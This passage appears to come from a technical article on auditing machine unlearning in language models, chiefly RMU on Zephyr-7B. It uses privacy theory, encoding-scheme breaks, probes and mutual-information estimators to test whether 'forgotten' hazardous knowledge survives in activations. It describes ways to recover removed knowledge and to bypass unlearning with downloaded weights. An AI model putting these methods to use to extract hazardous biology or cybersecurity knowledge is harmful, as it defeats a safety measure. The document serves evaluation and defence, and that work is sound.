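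Kairouz and colleagues prove that, for a two-valued secret, anyone holding the output of randomized response can simulate any other ε-private mechanism by processing that output further. By the data processing inequality, no such mechanism can leak more than randomized response, so the maximum leakage is exactly 1 − h(p).

Under some plausible definitions of privacy, a guarantee can fail when the output is processed further. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) describes a mechanism with four equally likely secrets and four outputs. Nine times out of ten, its output makes no secret more than 10/9 times as likely as before. The rest of the time, the output reveals much more. If someone merges the four outputs into two, every output makes some secret 6/5 times as likely as before, so the 10/9 limit that held 90% of the time now never holds. Such a guarantee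 is of little use for unlearning, because later layers and further training will process whatever information remains.

### How repeated answers add up

The guarantee covers one answer. If the interviewer asks the same person again and the person spins again, the errors are independent and begin to cancel. With 75% truthful answers, a majority of five is right with probability

10 · 0.75³ · 0.25² + 5 · 0.75⁴ · 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90

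and a majority of 21 is right more than 99% of the time. The five answers together leak 0.61 bits, against 0.19 for one. The probability ratios multiply, so k answers have a total of kε. For five answers at ε = ln 3, e^kε is 3⁵ = 243, and five matching answers do produce odds of 243 to 1.

*Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) calls this an averaging attack and describes the standard defense, which is to randomize once and reuse the stored answer. *RAPPOR* (2014), a system for collecting statistics from users' software, takes this approach. With a stored answer at ε = ln 3, the total privacy loss stays within ln 3 however many times the interviewer asks. The defense works fully only if the truth stays the same or changes in ways unrelated to its earlier values. Someone whose true answer gradually changes needs new random answers, and a series of related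 answers reveals more than a single stored one.

### What a fixed random target lacks

RAPPOR and RMU both reuse a random draw. RAPPOR draws a separate answer for each person and stores it in place of the truth, while RMU draws one random vector u and uses it to set the target for all forget-set text. An attacker can therefore estimate the target by averaging the activations of many forget-set texts and subtract that estimate, leaving the training errors and any information they carry.

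The map from prompt to activation is also deterministic, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so the probability of a particular activation given a particular prompt is either 1 or 0. If two prompts give different activations, the first prompt's activation has probability 1 under the first prompt and 0 under the second, and no finite ε can bound that ratio as the definition requires. Sampling makes the model's written answers random, but a user can estimate their probabilities by sampling as often as they like, and anyone with the weights can compute them exactly.

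A mechanism with infinite ε may leak only part of the secret. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) compares two mechanisms that have infinite ε and four possible secrets. The first reports the secret itself. The second reports one of three labels at random and never the fourth, where the missing label depends on the secret. If the secrets are equally likely, the first leaks 2 bits, while the second leaks 0.42 bits because it only lets an observer rule out one secret. RMU's ε is also infinite, so the definition gives no bound on its leakage, which has to be measured.

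Finally, an attacker who downloads the model has the weights that compute the scrambled activations, along with the 29 unedited layers. Warner's interviewer can know everything about the method except the outcome of each spin, but RMU has no hidden outcome. The attacker can compute activations for any prompt, compare them with the original model's if that model is public, as Zephyr-7B is, and remove or retrain the three edited layers.

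These differences change what a test score means. A mechanism that gives the right option to a four-way question 31.2% of the time and each wrong option 22.9% of the time has an ε of 0.31. It leaks 0.014 bits per answer, and no analysis of that answer could extract more. RMU brought Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology down to the same 31.2%, but that figure measures only what the model's later layers extract from the activations and doesn't limit what another method could extract from them.

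### A signal shrunk and shifted

A worked example shows how little a constant shift does. Suppose one number in an activation carries a signal about the answer, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Unlearning shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01 and adds a large constant, say 5. Someone then reads the number with independent Gaussian noise N of standard deviation 0.001. If S is the shrunken signal, the reading is

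Z = 5 + S + N

The entropy of a normal variable with variance σ² is ½ log₂(2πeσ²), whatever its mean. The reading has variance 0.01² + 0.001². Once S is known, only the noise is left, with variance 0.001². The mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

I(S;Z) = ½ log₂((0.01² + 0.001²)/0.001²) = ½ log₂ 101 ≈ 3.3 bits

This is enough to distinguish about ten levels of the signal. A shift of five million instead of 5 would give the same result. The shrinking did remove information, because the same reader would have got about 10 bits from the original signal.

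The same change looks much larger when measured by RMU's loss. If the target is 5, the average squared distance from it falls from 26 before unlearning (25 from the gap and 1 from the signal's variance) to 0.0001 afterwards. That is a factor of 260,000, yet a third of the information survives. If 100 numbers in the activation carry independent signals of this kind, 330 bits survive.

The noise in this example comes from the reader's measurement, not from the model. A reader ten times as precise gets 6.6 bits, and each further tenfold improvement adds 3.3 bits. In practice the noise comes mainly from rounding, so the size of the shift can matter, because computers store larger numbers less precisely. Near 5, the 16-bit format bfloat16 has steps of about 0.03, which would erase most of a signal with a standard deviation of 0.01. But someone who has the weights can run the model in 32-bit arithmetic,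 where the steps near 5 are about half a millionth.

### Two random encodings that failed

InstaHide and NeuraCrypt were attempts to protect private images with random transformations. In both, the owner encodes the images and publishes the encodings, on which anyone can then train an ordinary model. Neither came with a bound like the one for randomized response, and attackers broke both.

InstaHide blends several images together pixel by pixel, then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. Its designers published a challenge with 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images, each of which appeared in 50 encodings. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images.

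They began by taking absolute values, which removes the effect of the sign flips because the flips completely randomize each pixel's sign but leave its magnitude unchanged. Next they trained a neural network to recognize when two encodings came from the same image, and used it to group the encodings. Each group gave a system of noisy linear equations for the original pixels, which they solved.

InstaHide drew new randomness for every encoding but did not limit how much each one revealed. With 50 encodings per image, the leaked information added up, as it does in randomized response when an interviewer keeps asking the same question. Blending more images into each encoding made the attack stronger. With access to the public images that InstaHide mixes in, Carlini and colleagues could usually reconstruct an image from a single encoding.

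NeuraCrypt is closer to random-target unlearning. The data owner draws one neural network with random weights, keeps it secret, and passes every image through it in small patches. The network adds a fixed vector for each patch's position, and the owner then shuffles the patches into a new random order for each image. In the designers' challenge, the attacker receives a set of images and their encodings and must match them. If the scheme were secure, the attacker would get about one match right by chance. Carlini, Garg and colleagues matched all 14,643 images correctly in under six hours on one machine (*NeuraCrypt is not private*, 2021).

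The attack began with a slight advantage in matching images to their encodings and ended with a copy of the secret network. A neural network trained on other random encoders classified whether a patch and an encoded patch belonged together with up to 80% accuracy, which was enough to match a few percent of the images. The position vectors were the same for every image, so patches from the same position resembled each other, which revealed how they had been shuffled. Restoring their order made more of the matches correct. Carlini and colleagues then used the matched pairs to train the copy. The secret network has about 30 million parameters, and each pair supplies half a million known numbers, so 60 pairs are enough to determine it.

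NeuraCrypt failed because it used the same random function for every image, so whatever an attacker learned from one image helped with the next. RMU also uses one function for every input, and its attacker starts from an easier position because the downloaded model includes the function.

InstaHide and NeuraCrypt encodings had to stay useful for training, so they had to keep a good deal of information. RMU's activations on forget-set text don't have to be useful for anything, so training could in principle remove all the information from them. The two breaks show that an encoding can look like noise to its designers and pass their tests while still containing nearly the whole original, but they don't prove that RMU's activations are recoverable.

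### What a real guarantee would need

A designer can get a proof for the activations alone in two ways. One is to make the output exactly constant. Suppose a filter detects text on the forget subject and replaces every token's activation at layer 7 with exactly c·u. Within the flagged text, the later layers then receive nothing that depends on the question, so ε is zero. Carlini and colleagues mention the constant encoding as the trivial example of a private but useless scheme, but unlearning is supposed to make the activations useless on forget-set text. If the filter flags harmless text by mistake, such as a student's question about how vaccines work, that text gets the same constant activation as a question about weaponizing a virus. Hazardous text that the filter misses gets no protection.

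The other way is to add noise, and the Gaussian formula gives the amount. Among signals with the same variance, a normally distributed one leaks the most, so the formula gives an upper bound for any signal. To limit the leak from one number to 0.19 bits, the amount a 75% truthful answer leaks, the noise needs a standard deviation 1.8 times the signal's. But Zephyr-7B's activations have 4,096 numbers, and their leaks can add up. Limiting the total for one token to 0.19 bits requires noise about 125 times as large as the signal in every number, and a prompt has many tokens. Hardly anything usable would remain, so the designer would again need a filter to leave other text unaffected.

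Gaussian noise also doesn't satisfy the strict definition of local differential privacy. It satisfies a looser one that adds a small allowance δ to the permitted probabilities. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) shows that the looser definition doesn't usefully limit mutual information for a whole database, because a mechanism that meets it can leak nearly every bit even when δ is exponentially small. A designer who uses Gaussian noise should therefore calculate the leak in bits separately.

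These guarantees hold only if the attacker does not control the computation. An attacker who has the weights can delete the filter or the line of code that adds the noise, so the guarantees can work for a model behind a company's server but not for one that people can download. Even on a server, an attacker can average away noise that is new for each query, so the designer has to reuse stored noise or limit the number of queries.

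A guarantee for a downloadable model has to apply to the weights. If two possible worlds differ in the answer, the probability of producing any given unlearned weights must differ between them by at most a factor of e^ε. Retraining without the text achieves this with ε = 0, provided that nothing else in the training data reveals the answer, but unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. Adding noise to the finished weights would work only if the designer knew how much a fact could have changed them. Nobody knows this for a large model, and enough noise to cover the worst case would damage everything else the model has learned.

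The best-developed alternative is to limit each example's influence from the start. DP-SGD, the usual method, caps the gradient from every training example and adds Gaussian noise to each update. This reduces accuracy, and the values of ε used in practice can give weak guarantees. In an experiment by Steinke and colleagues on a small image classifier, the theoretical limit was ε = 4. If we ignore the small allowance δ, this limit allows an attacker to guess correctly up to 98% of the time whether a given image was in the training data. Their audit included or left out each test image by a coin flip and counted how many flips an attacker guessed correctly. It concluded that the true ε was at least 1.8, which corresponds to guessing correctly 86% of the time.

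Stronger protection makes each answer less informative. Kairouz and colleagues find that, for telling two populations apart, n answers under local privacy are only about as informative as ε²n ordinary ones when ε is small. At ε = 0.1, a sample of 10,000 is therefore equivalent to roughly 100 ordinary answers. Protection is also weaker for hazardous knowledge because the same fact usually appears in many documents. If ε limits the effect of changing one page, the limit for a fact that appears on ten pages is 10ε. At ε = 1, the permitted ratio is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is practically no protection.

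## Measuring leakage with probes

No formula gives an upper limit on how much information RMU's activations leak, so an auditor has to measure the leak, usually with a probe. The auditor freezes the unlearned model, runs questions about the forget subject through it, and trains the probe to predict the right answers from the activations. If the probe beats chance on facts outside its training data, the activations carry usable information about the answers, although some of that information may come from the question itself.

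### The procedure

1. Choose the layers and tokens. The auditor should test every layer, because later layers can make an answer easier to read. Most probes read the last token of the question, although other tokens may hold part of the answer.
2. Choose the label. For a multiple-choice question, this is the position of the right option. The auditor should shuffle the options so that every position is equally likely. For an open question, the label is the text of the answer.
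3. Choose the probe family and its size limits. Common choices are a linear classifier, a small MLP, and an attention probe, which combines the activations of many tokens.
4. Divide the facts, not just the questions, into training, validation and test sets.
5. Train the probe on the training facts. Use the validation facts to choose the layer, the length of training and the penalty on large coefficients.
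6. Measure log loss and accuracy on the test facts, once, and report both with their margins of error.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 on the controls.

The split in step 4 is easy to get wrong. If the auditor splits TOFU's questions at random, with 80% for training, the probe sees about 16 of the 20 answers about each author, and these can reveal the other four. For example, a probe that has learned the titles of an author's books can predict the genre. Putting all of an author's questions on the same side of the split prevents this, because the probe can then learn only how the model represents right answers in general. But such a probe can easily miss knowledge. If the model represents each author's facts in a different way, a rule learned from some authors won't work for the others.

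Choosing the layer on the validation set prevents a lucky test score from inflating the reported accuracy. On 600 four-way test questions, random guessing scores 25% on average, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best of 32 layers would score nearly 29% on average even if every probe performed at chance.

### Controls

The simplest control is the original model. If the probe fails there too, its failure on the unlearned model means nothing.

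Shuffled labels test whether the probe is memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. On the real task, a linear probe scored 97.2% and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%, so much more of the MLP's score on the real task could come from memorization. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units lowered its score on the random tags to 80.6% and left its score on the real task almost unchanged. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

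For unlearning, the auditor can give each TOFU author a random answer and use it for every question about that author. If the data is split correctly, the probe should score at chance on the test authors. A higher score means that the same authors appear in both the training and test sets.

Probes can also score well by recognizing a question's topic. If "yes" is the right answer to most questions about one virus, a probe that recognizes the virus will beat chance. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could similarly predict a model's success just from the position of a hidden state. The paper therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The auditor can shuffle labels within each topic in the same way, and count as evidence only the real probe's gain over a probe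 trained on the shuffled labels. Scores from a single shuffle can vary by chance, so the auditor should repeat it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten shuffles across three training runs of each model, with probes of the same size and training budget. On a task with a 50% baseline, the average control scores stayed within 0.2 points of that baseline.

Probing an untrained network shows how much a probe can extract from the question alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that probes do surprisingly well on randomly initialized models. It replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number rises when the probe needs many examples to learn, and it separates trained from untrained networks much more clearly than accuracy does.

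The difference between the scores on real and shuffled labels is less useful for comparing models. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels drops substantially when the activations come from a random model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. RMU moves forget-set activations closer together, which probably makes random labels harder to memorize. The difference could then grow after unlearning even if the model held no more information than before.

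The most important control is a reference model that never learned the facts. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) show why, using image classifiers. They made models forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, then trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations using labeled images from all ten classes.

| Model | Model's own accuracy on the forgotten class | Linear probe's accuracy on it |
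|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0% | 92.5% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% |

The probe scores above the 10% expected from guessing on every model, including the retrained model, which never saw the class. Features that distinguish the other nine classes also help to distinguish the tenth, and the probe learned the rest from its own labeled images. The evidence of incomplete forgetting is therefore the random-label model's 15-point lead over the retrained model. NegGrad+, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, shows no such lead.

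One retrained model may be an unreliable standard. When Gao and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-100, the probe scored 85.2% on the retrained model and 75.0% on the original. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrained ten models with different random seeds and used the spread among them as the reference. They measured similarity with CKA, which compares how two models arrange the same images relative to one another and equals 1 when the arrangements match. On images of the forgotten class, another retrained model scored 0.80 against the ten, while a model unlearned with SCRUB scored 0.52, although its accuracy on the class was zero. The original model scored 0.58, so SCRUB had made the activations less like those of the retrained models. A low score doesn't prove leakage, since the lowest, 0.02, came from a model so damaged that it recognized only 28% of the images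 it was supposed to still recognize.

### Converting scores to bits

Log loss converts to bits directly. Pimentel and colleagues derive the bound from the fact that a probe's expected log loss equals H(Y|Z) plus the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. A KL divergence is never negative, so

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − log loss

For four equally likely options, a held-out log loss of 1.5 bits implies at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits of information. Most software reports log loss in nats, so the auditor must first convert it to bits.

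If only the accuracy is available, Fano's inequality gives a bound. Let e be the probe's error rate, m the number of possible answers and h the binary entropy. Then

H(Y|Z) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(m − 1)

The proof, as in *Quantum information theory*, splits the remaining uncertainty into two parts. The first is uncertainty about whether the guess is right, which is at most h(e) bits. The second is uncertainty about the answer once we know whether the guess is right. This is zero if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, which happens with probability e, at most m − 1 answers remain, so the uncertainty is at most log₂(m − 1) bits.

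With four equally likely options and 60% accuracy, e is 0.4. The right-hand side is 0.97 + 0.4 · 1.58 = 1.60 bits, so the activations carry at least 2 − 1.60 = 0.40 bits. At 30% accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.88 + 0.7 · 1.58 = 1.99 bits, so the minimum is only 0.01 bits.

| Accuracy on four equally likely options | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 30% | 0.01 bits |
| 40% | 0.08 bits |
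| 60% | 0.40 bits |
| 80% | 0.96 bits |
| 100% | 2 bits |

Fano's bound equals the log-loss bound for a probe that is equally confident about every question. At 60% accuracy, such a probe gives its chosen option a probability of 60% and each other option 13.3%. A probe that is more confident on the questions it gets right reveals more. Suppose it gives the correct option a probability of 100% on 47% of the questions, and guesses on the rest, giving each option 25%. Its accuracy is still 60%, but the log-loss bound is 0.93 bits.

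Overconfidence can make the log-loss bound weaker than Fano's. If the probe gives 97% to its chosen option every time and is right 60% of the time, its log loss is about 2.7 bits. The log-loss bound is then negative, and so useless, while Fano's bound is still 0.40 bits. The auditor can often correct this by using the validation facts to rescale the probe's probabilities, but should report both bounds either way.

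Some audits use a weaker form of Fano's inequality, which replaces h(e) with its maximum of 1 bit. Goel and colleagues give such a form for their two-way membership labels. In bits, it is

e ≥ H(Y) − I(Y;Z) − 1

A two-way label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so the right-hand side is never above zero, and every error rate satisfies the inequality whatever the activations contain. The conclusion that a low error rate implies the activations contain information about the label is true, but it doesn't follow from this form of the inequality. It does follow from the full inequality. For example, 90% accuracy on a balanced two-way label implies that the activations contain at least 0.53 bits of information about it.

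These bounds assume that the auditor knows the exact accuracy. With 600 test questions, a measured accuracy of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points. At the lower end, 26.3%, the minimum falls below 0.001 bits.

Both conversions give only a lower bound on the information in the activations. If a probe scores at chance, that bound is zero bits, so the activations may still carry information.

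### RMU under linear probes

When Li and colleagues introduced RMU, they trained a four-way linear probe at every layer of their RMU models on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was only slightly better than random for both subjects and both model sizes. They concluded that RMU does more than superficially hide the knowledge. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, also found no meaningful information when they probed an RMU version of Zephyr-7B.

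These results show that RMU makes the answers hard to recover with a linear probe, but they don't show that it removes them from the activations. This is because, with fewer than 2,000 training questions, a linear probe on Zephyr-7B's activations can usually fit every example without finding a rule that works on new ones.

A probe's result also applies only to the prompts tested. Jang and colleagues probed a model unlearned with a second method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), using the original questions and again with Hindi filler text in front of them. The filler raised the probe's accuracy to a high level, although the questions and model were the same.

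An auditor who uses only a linear probe can miss nearly all of the information that an attention probe would find. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to exam questions with four options. A linear probe reached 31.9% accuracy and an attention probe 88.0%. If the four answers are equally common, Fano's inequality implies that the probes extracted at least 0.02 and 1.28 bits of information about the answer, respectively.

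### Probes that generate text

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, September 2026) contradicted the clean results for RMU with a different kind of probe, trained to write out the forgotten answers. At each layer, the researchers attached a copy of the unlearned model's output layer, which computes the logits. They froze the rest of the model and trained the copy on 80% of the forget set's question-answer pairs, for at most 50 passes through the data, stopping early if progress stalled. The probe then generated answers to the other 20% of the questions one token at a time, with the model processing each new token before the probe chose the next.

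This probe is still linear except for the final conversion into probabilities, but it is far larger than the earlier ones. For Zephyr-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has 131 million coefficients, compared with about 16,000 for a four-way linear probe.

The TOFU experiments tested RMU and two methods that lower the probability of the forgotten answers, NPO (negative preference optimization) and its simpler variant SimNPO. A separate model judged whether each generated answer implied the true one. Nearly all the unlearned models leaked more through the probes than through their own answers.

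The tests on MUSE's news articles covered five unlearning methods, but not RMU. The probes recovered substantial verbatim text at several layers. On short factual questions, probes on the final layers did better than the models' own answers.

The WMDP biology results are the most relevant to scrambling. Reisizadeh and colleagues turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and had a language model grade the answers for hazardous content. On the original multiple-choice test, RMU appeared to forget far more than SimNPO and NPO, which still scored 41.6% and 42.5%. But RMU leaked substantially more than either method under the text-generating probes.

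Some of RMU's leakage is unavoidable. Layers 1 to 4 of Zephyr-7B come before the edited layers, so a probe trained this way on them gives exactly the same result before and after unlearning. The informative layers are 7 and above.

### The theorem behind the text-generating probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove a theorem on how a model's outputs can hide what its activations contain. They write the last activation R as

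R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)·v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average activation, v is any unit vector, and S is the sensitive content, such as the right answer. μ_S is the average position along v for content S, ζ is the rest of the variation along v, and ξ is everything perpendicular to v. Any activation can be written this way.

The output layer is nearly blind to v if a step along it changes every logit by almost the same amount, because the output probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Let ε be the largest deviation from an equal change for a step of length 1. The theorem then gives two bounds, in nats:

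I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S;output | context) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

The context is the text so far, and τ² is the variance of ζ. N is the entropy power, which equals the variance for a normal distribution and is less than the variance for any other. For example, if μ_S is normal with variance 100, τ is 1 and ε is 0.01, the activation carries at least 3.3 bits about the content, and the output carries at most 0.014 bits.

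The proof assumes that ζ is normally distributed noise and that ζ and ξ are independent of both the context and the content. A language model doesn't meet this assumption. Its activations are deterministic, so the context and the content together determine ζ exactly. It could then be independent of them only if it were constant, which normally distributed noise isn't.

The first bound also fails when the list of possible answers is finite. μ_S then takes only finitely many values, so its entropy power is zero and the bound is zero bits, even if the activation identifies the answer perfectly.

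Even without the theorem, a simple example shows that activations can hold information that doesn't affect the output. If an activation has two numbers and the output layer uses only the first, the second can hold the answer without changing the output. Yong and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers, in which an unlearned model gives exactly the same outputs as a retrained one but has different activations. Neither proof shows that a particular unlearning method leaves information in the activations this way, so the case against RMU depends on the experiments.

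### Whether the probe supplies the answers

A probe with 131 million coefficients can memorize a few hundred training answers. This helps on the test questions only if the training answers reveal the test answers, which they may in these experiments. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting the data by question-answer pair rather than by author or article. TOFU's forget set had 400 pairs covering 20 authors, so a random split would put nearly every author in both the training and test sets.

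The test sets were also small. The TOFU set had 80 pairs and the MUSE factual set had 20, so each question counted for five points of the MUSE score.

One of their examples shows why a reference model is needed. A MUSE question asks in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned with three methods gave wrong years, but the probes at layer 28 produced the right one, 2005, for all three. The couple entered a civil partnership in December 2005, which newspapers around the world reported. A model that had never seen the BBC article could infer the year of the party from that, so the probes' success doesn't show that the article's content survived.

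Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original, but they don't report results for shuffled labels, an untrained network or a model trained without the forget set. TOFU would have made the last comparison easy.

Comparing methods is a partial substitute. The probes had the same design and questions for RMU, NPO and SimNPO, so the probes' own learning is unlikely to explain all of RMU's extra leakage on WMDP. But RMU changes only three layers, and the other methods may have damaged the models' general ability to represent text, which would make any answer harder to generate. The experiment is good evidence that RMU leaves more recoverable material than its multiple-choice score suggests, but it is unknown how much of that material is forgotten knowledge.

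A control with shuffled labels rules out some errors in the test, but it can't show on its own whether a capable probe reads information out or computes the answer itself. In *Reasoning Theater*, a probe trained on random labels predicted the final answers no better than chance, which the paper takes as a sign that the real probe isn't doing extra computation. But random labels for different questions have no pattern to learn, so even a probe with unlimited computing power would fail on new questions.

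A better control measures how well the probe does without access to the model's knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) applies this control to language models that describe another model's activations in words. On some tasks, the describing model did just as well when given only the original input text, so its success on those tasks was not evidence about the other model. The equivalent in an unlearning audit is to train the same text-generating probe on a reference model and compare the scores.

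Text-generating probes also need a shuffled-label control, in which the auditor pairs each training question with the answer to a different question. The probe then learns the style and vocabulary of the answers but not their content. Matching the style alone raises the score on measures based on shared words, and this control shows by how much.

### Training against the probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues turned their probe into an unlearning method called PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression). It minimizes

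L_forget + α · L_retain − β · L_probe

L_forget is NPO's loss, which lowers the probability of the forget-set answers. L_retain is the ordinary loss for predicting retain-set text. L_probe is the average loss of probes trained to predict forget-set text at four chosen layers. Subtracting L_probe rewards the model for making the probes' predictions worse. The extra computation added about two hours to training runs that otherwise took one or two.

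On TOFU, PARS had the lowest leakage in the model's own answers. Each score is the percentage of generated answers that imply the true answer. Relearning here means 75 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forget set.

| Method | Forget set | Forget set after relearning | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | not tested | 30.9 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
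| PARS | 13.0 | 20.4 | 34.7 |

PARS did better than NPO before relearning but only tied with it afterwards. On MUSE, PARS resisted relearning better than SAM, a version of NPO designed for that purpose. After 75 relearning steps, verbatim recall was 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM, and factual recall was 45.3 and 50.1. PARS's scores were therefore 35% and 10% lower. The paper's text gives 61% and 19%, which don't match its results table.

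Another reported success may be a sign of leakage. Min-K%++ measures how unlikely a text's least expected tokens are under the model, in standard deviations from the average token. The original model scored −1.8 on the forget set, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better forgetting, but there is no reason to expect such a low score from a model that had never seen the text. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities could use such a score to identify the texts that the developer tried to remove.

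After training a model against a probe, the developer can't use that probe's failure to measure how much information remains. Suppose one number in an activation is +1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and a probe has learned this rule. Training can reverse the sign, so that the probe gets every answer wrong with a very high loss. But the number still carries as much information as before, and a newly trained probe would read it perfectly. The PARS formula would prevent this because its probes are always the best possible ones for the current model, but a real training run can only approximate them.

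Retraining the same kind of probe isn't enough either. PARS trains the model to hide information from probes of a particular form at particular layers. This training could move the information to other layers, or into combinations of numbers that an MLP can decode but a linear map can't. In the stag party example, the probe on the PARS model produced nonsense at layer 28, but that was one of the four layers PARS had trained against on MUSE.

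An auditor of such a model should therefore train new probes from random initial coefficients, include MLP and attention probes, and test every layer, especially the layers that training did not target.

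## Estimating mutual information against a reference model

A probe has to assign a probability to every possible answer, which is easy with four options and hard when the answer is a sentence. A trained critic only has to score how well an activation and a proposed answer fit together. An auditor can use these scores to estimate the mutual information between activations and answers in the unlearned model, then subtract the same estimate for a reference model that never had the knowledge.

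### Scoring true pairs against mismatched ones

The widely used estimator InfoNCE works on batches. Suppose a batch contains K questions, with activations z₁ to z_K and correct answers y₁ to y_K. For each activation, the critic scores all K answers, of which one is correct and the rest belong to other questions. Training raises the score s of the true pairs relative to the mismatched ones. The estimate is the average over the batch of

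log₂ [ K · exp(s(z_k, y_k)) / Σ_j exp(s(z_k, y_j)) ]

The fraction is K times the share of the total that goes to the correct answer. In a batch of four, a share of 70% contributes log₂(4 · 0.7) = 1.49 bits, and a share of 25%, which is what guessing gives, contributes nothing. The share is at most 1, so the estimate is at most log₂ K, or 7 bits for a batch of 128, however much information the activations contain.

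The InfoNCE estimate is a lower bound on I(Y;Z). The critic in effect guesses the position of the correct answer, which is placed at random in a list of K answers, and its shares are its probabilities for each position. InfoNCE is log₂ K, the initial uncertainty about the position, minus the critic's log loss. On average, no guesser's log loss is below the uncertainty that remains given the activation and the list, so the estimate is at most the information they give about the position. The list alone gives no information about the position, and the activation helps only through its connection with the correct answer, so this information can't exceed I(Y;Z). As with probes, the bound holds for pairs outside the critic's training data.

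The estimate is also too low for a binary label, because many of the mismatched labels equal the correct one. Suppose the activations fully determine a balanced label. In a batch of two, the other pair has the same label half the time, and then even a perfect critic can do no better than chance, so the estimate averages 0.5 bits instead of the true 1 bit. In a batch of 128, it averages 0.99 bits. An ordinary probe is simpler for such labels, since its log loss gives a bound that doesn't depend on a batch.

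Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* that a critic network trained this way can exaggerate one small difference between samples and ignore all the others, because one difference is enough to pick out the true pair. With free text, such as a batch of TOFU answers, the critic could score highly by matching most answers to their questions based only on whether each question asks for a date or a city. The auditor can prevent this by drawing the mismatched answers from questions of the same type, such as other authors' birthplaces. The estimate then covers only what the activation reveals beyond the type of question.

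### How much information a sample can certify

A larger batch raises InfoNCE's limit, but no estimator avoids a limit of this kind. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N samples and returns a number which, for every possible distribution, is at most the true mutual information 99% of the time. They prove that, for N of at least 50, the number is at most

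2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time, on any data whatever.

The proof relies on the birthday paradox. It takes a distribution with an enormous number of possible outcomes, keeps the most common ones (some multiple of N²), and spreads the remaining probability evenly over an equal number of others. In N draws, neither distribution is likely to produce any of its rare outcomes twice. Only the pattern of repeats in a sample gives information about entropy, so samples from the two distributions look alike. But the new distribution has a limited number of outcomes, so its entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that doesn't overestimate the new distribution's entropy must stay below that limit, and must therefore do the same for the old distribution. Mutual information is never larger than entropy, so the same limit applies to estimates of it.

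The limit that sample size places on the bound hardly matters for a multiple-choice audit. WMDP's 3,668 questions allow a bound of up to 21.4 nats (31 bits), while a four-way answer carries at most 2 bits and a two-way label at most 1. The limit does matter for free text, because TOFU's 400 forget-set pairs allow a bound of at most 24.5 bits, and certifying 120 bits would take about 10¹⁷ samples.

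That figure of 120 bits comes from the same paper's experiments with an alternative, the difference of entropies. This method trains one model to predict a text without other input and a second to predict it from a related text, then subtracts the second model's log loss from the first's. Ethayarajh and colleagues calculate usable information the same way. McAllester and Stratos compared the method with other estimators on artificial data with known mutual information. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on 128 new samples at a time and tuned its settings to bring the estimate as close as possible to the true value. MINE, in the table, is another estimator based on a trained critic. The figures are in nats, and ln 128 is 4.85.

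| True value | InfoNCE | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE gives almost the same estimate whether the true mutual information is 18 nats or 106. MINE can give higher estimates but is unstable, and McAllester and Stratos found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

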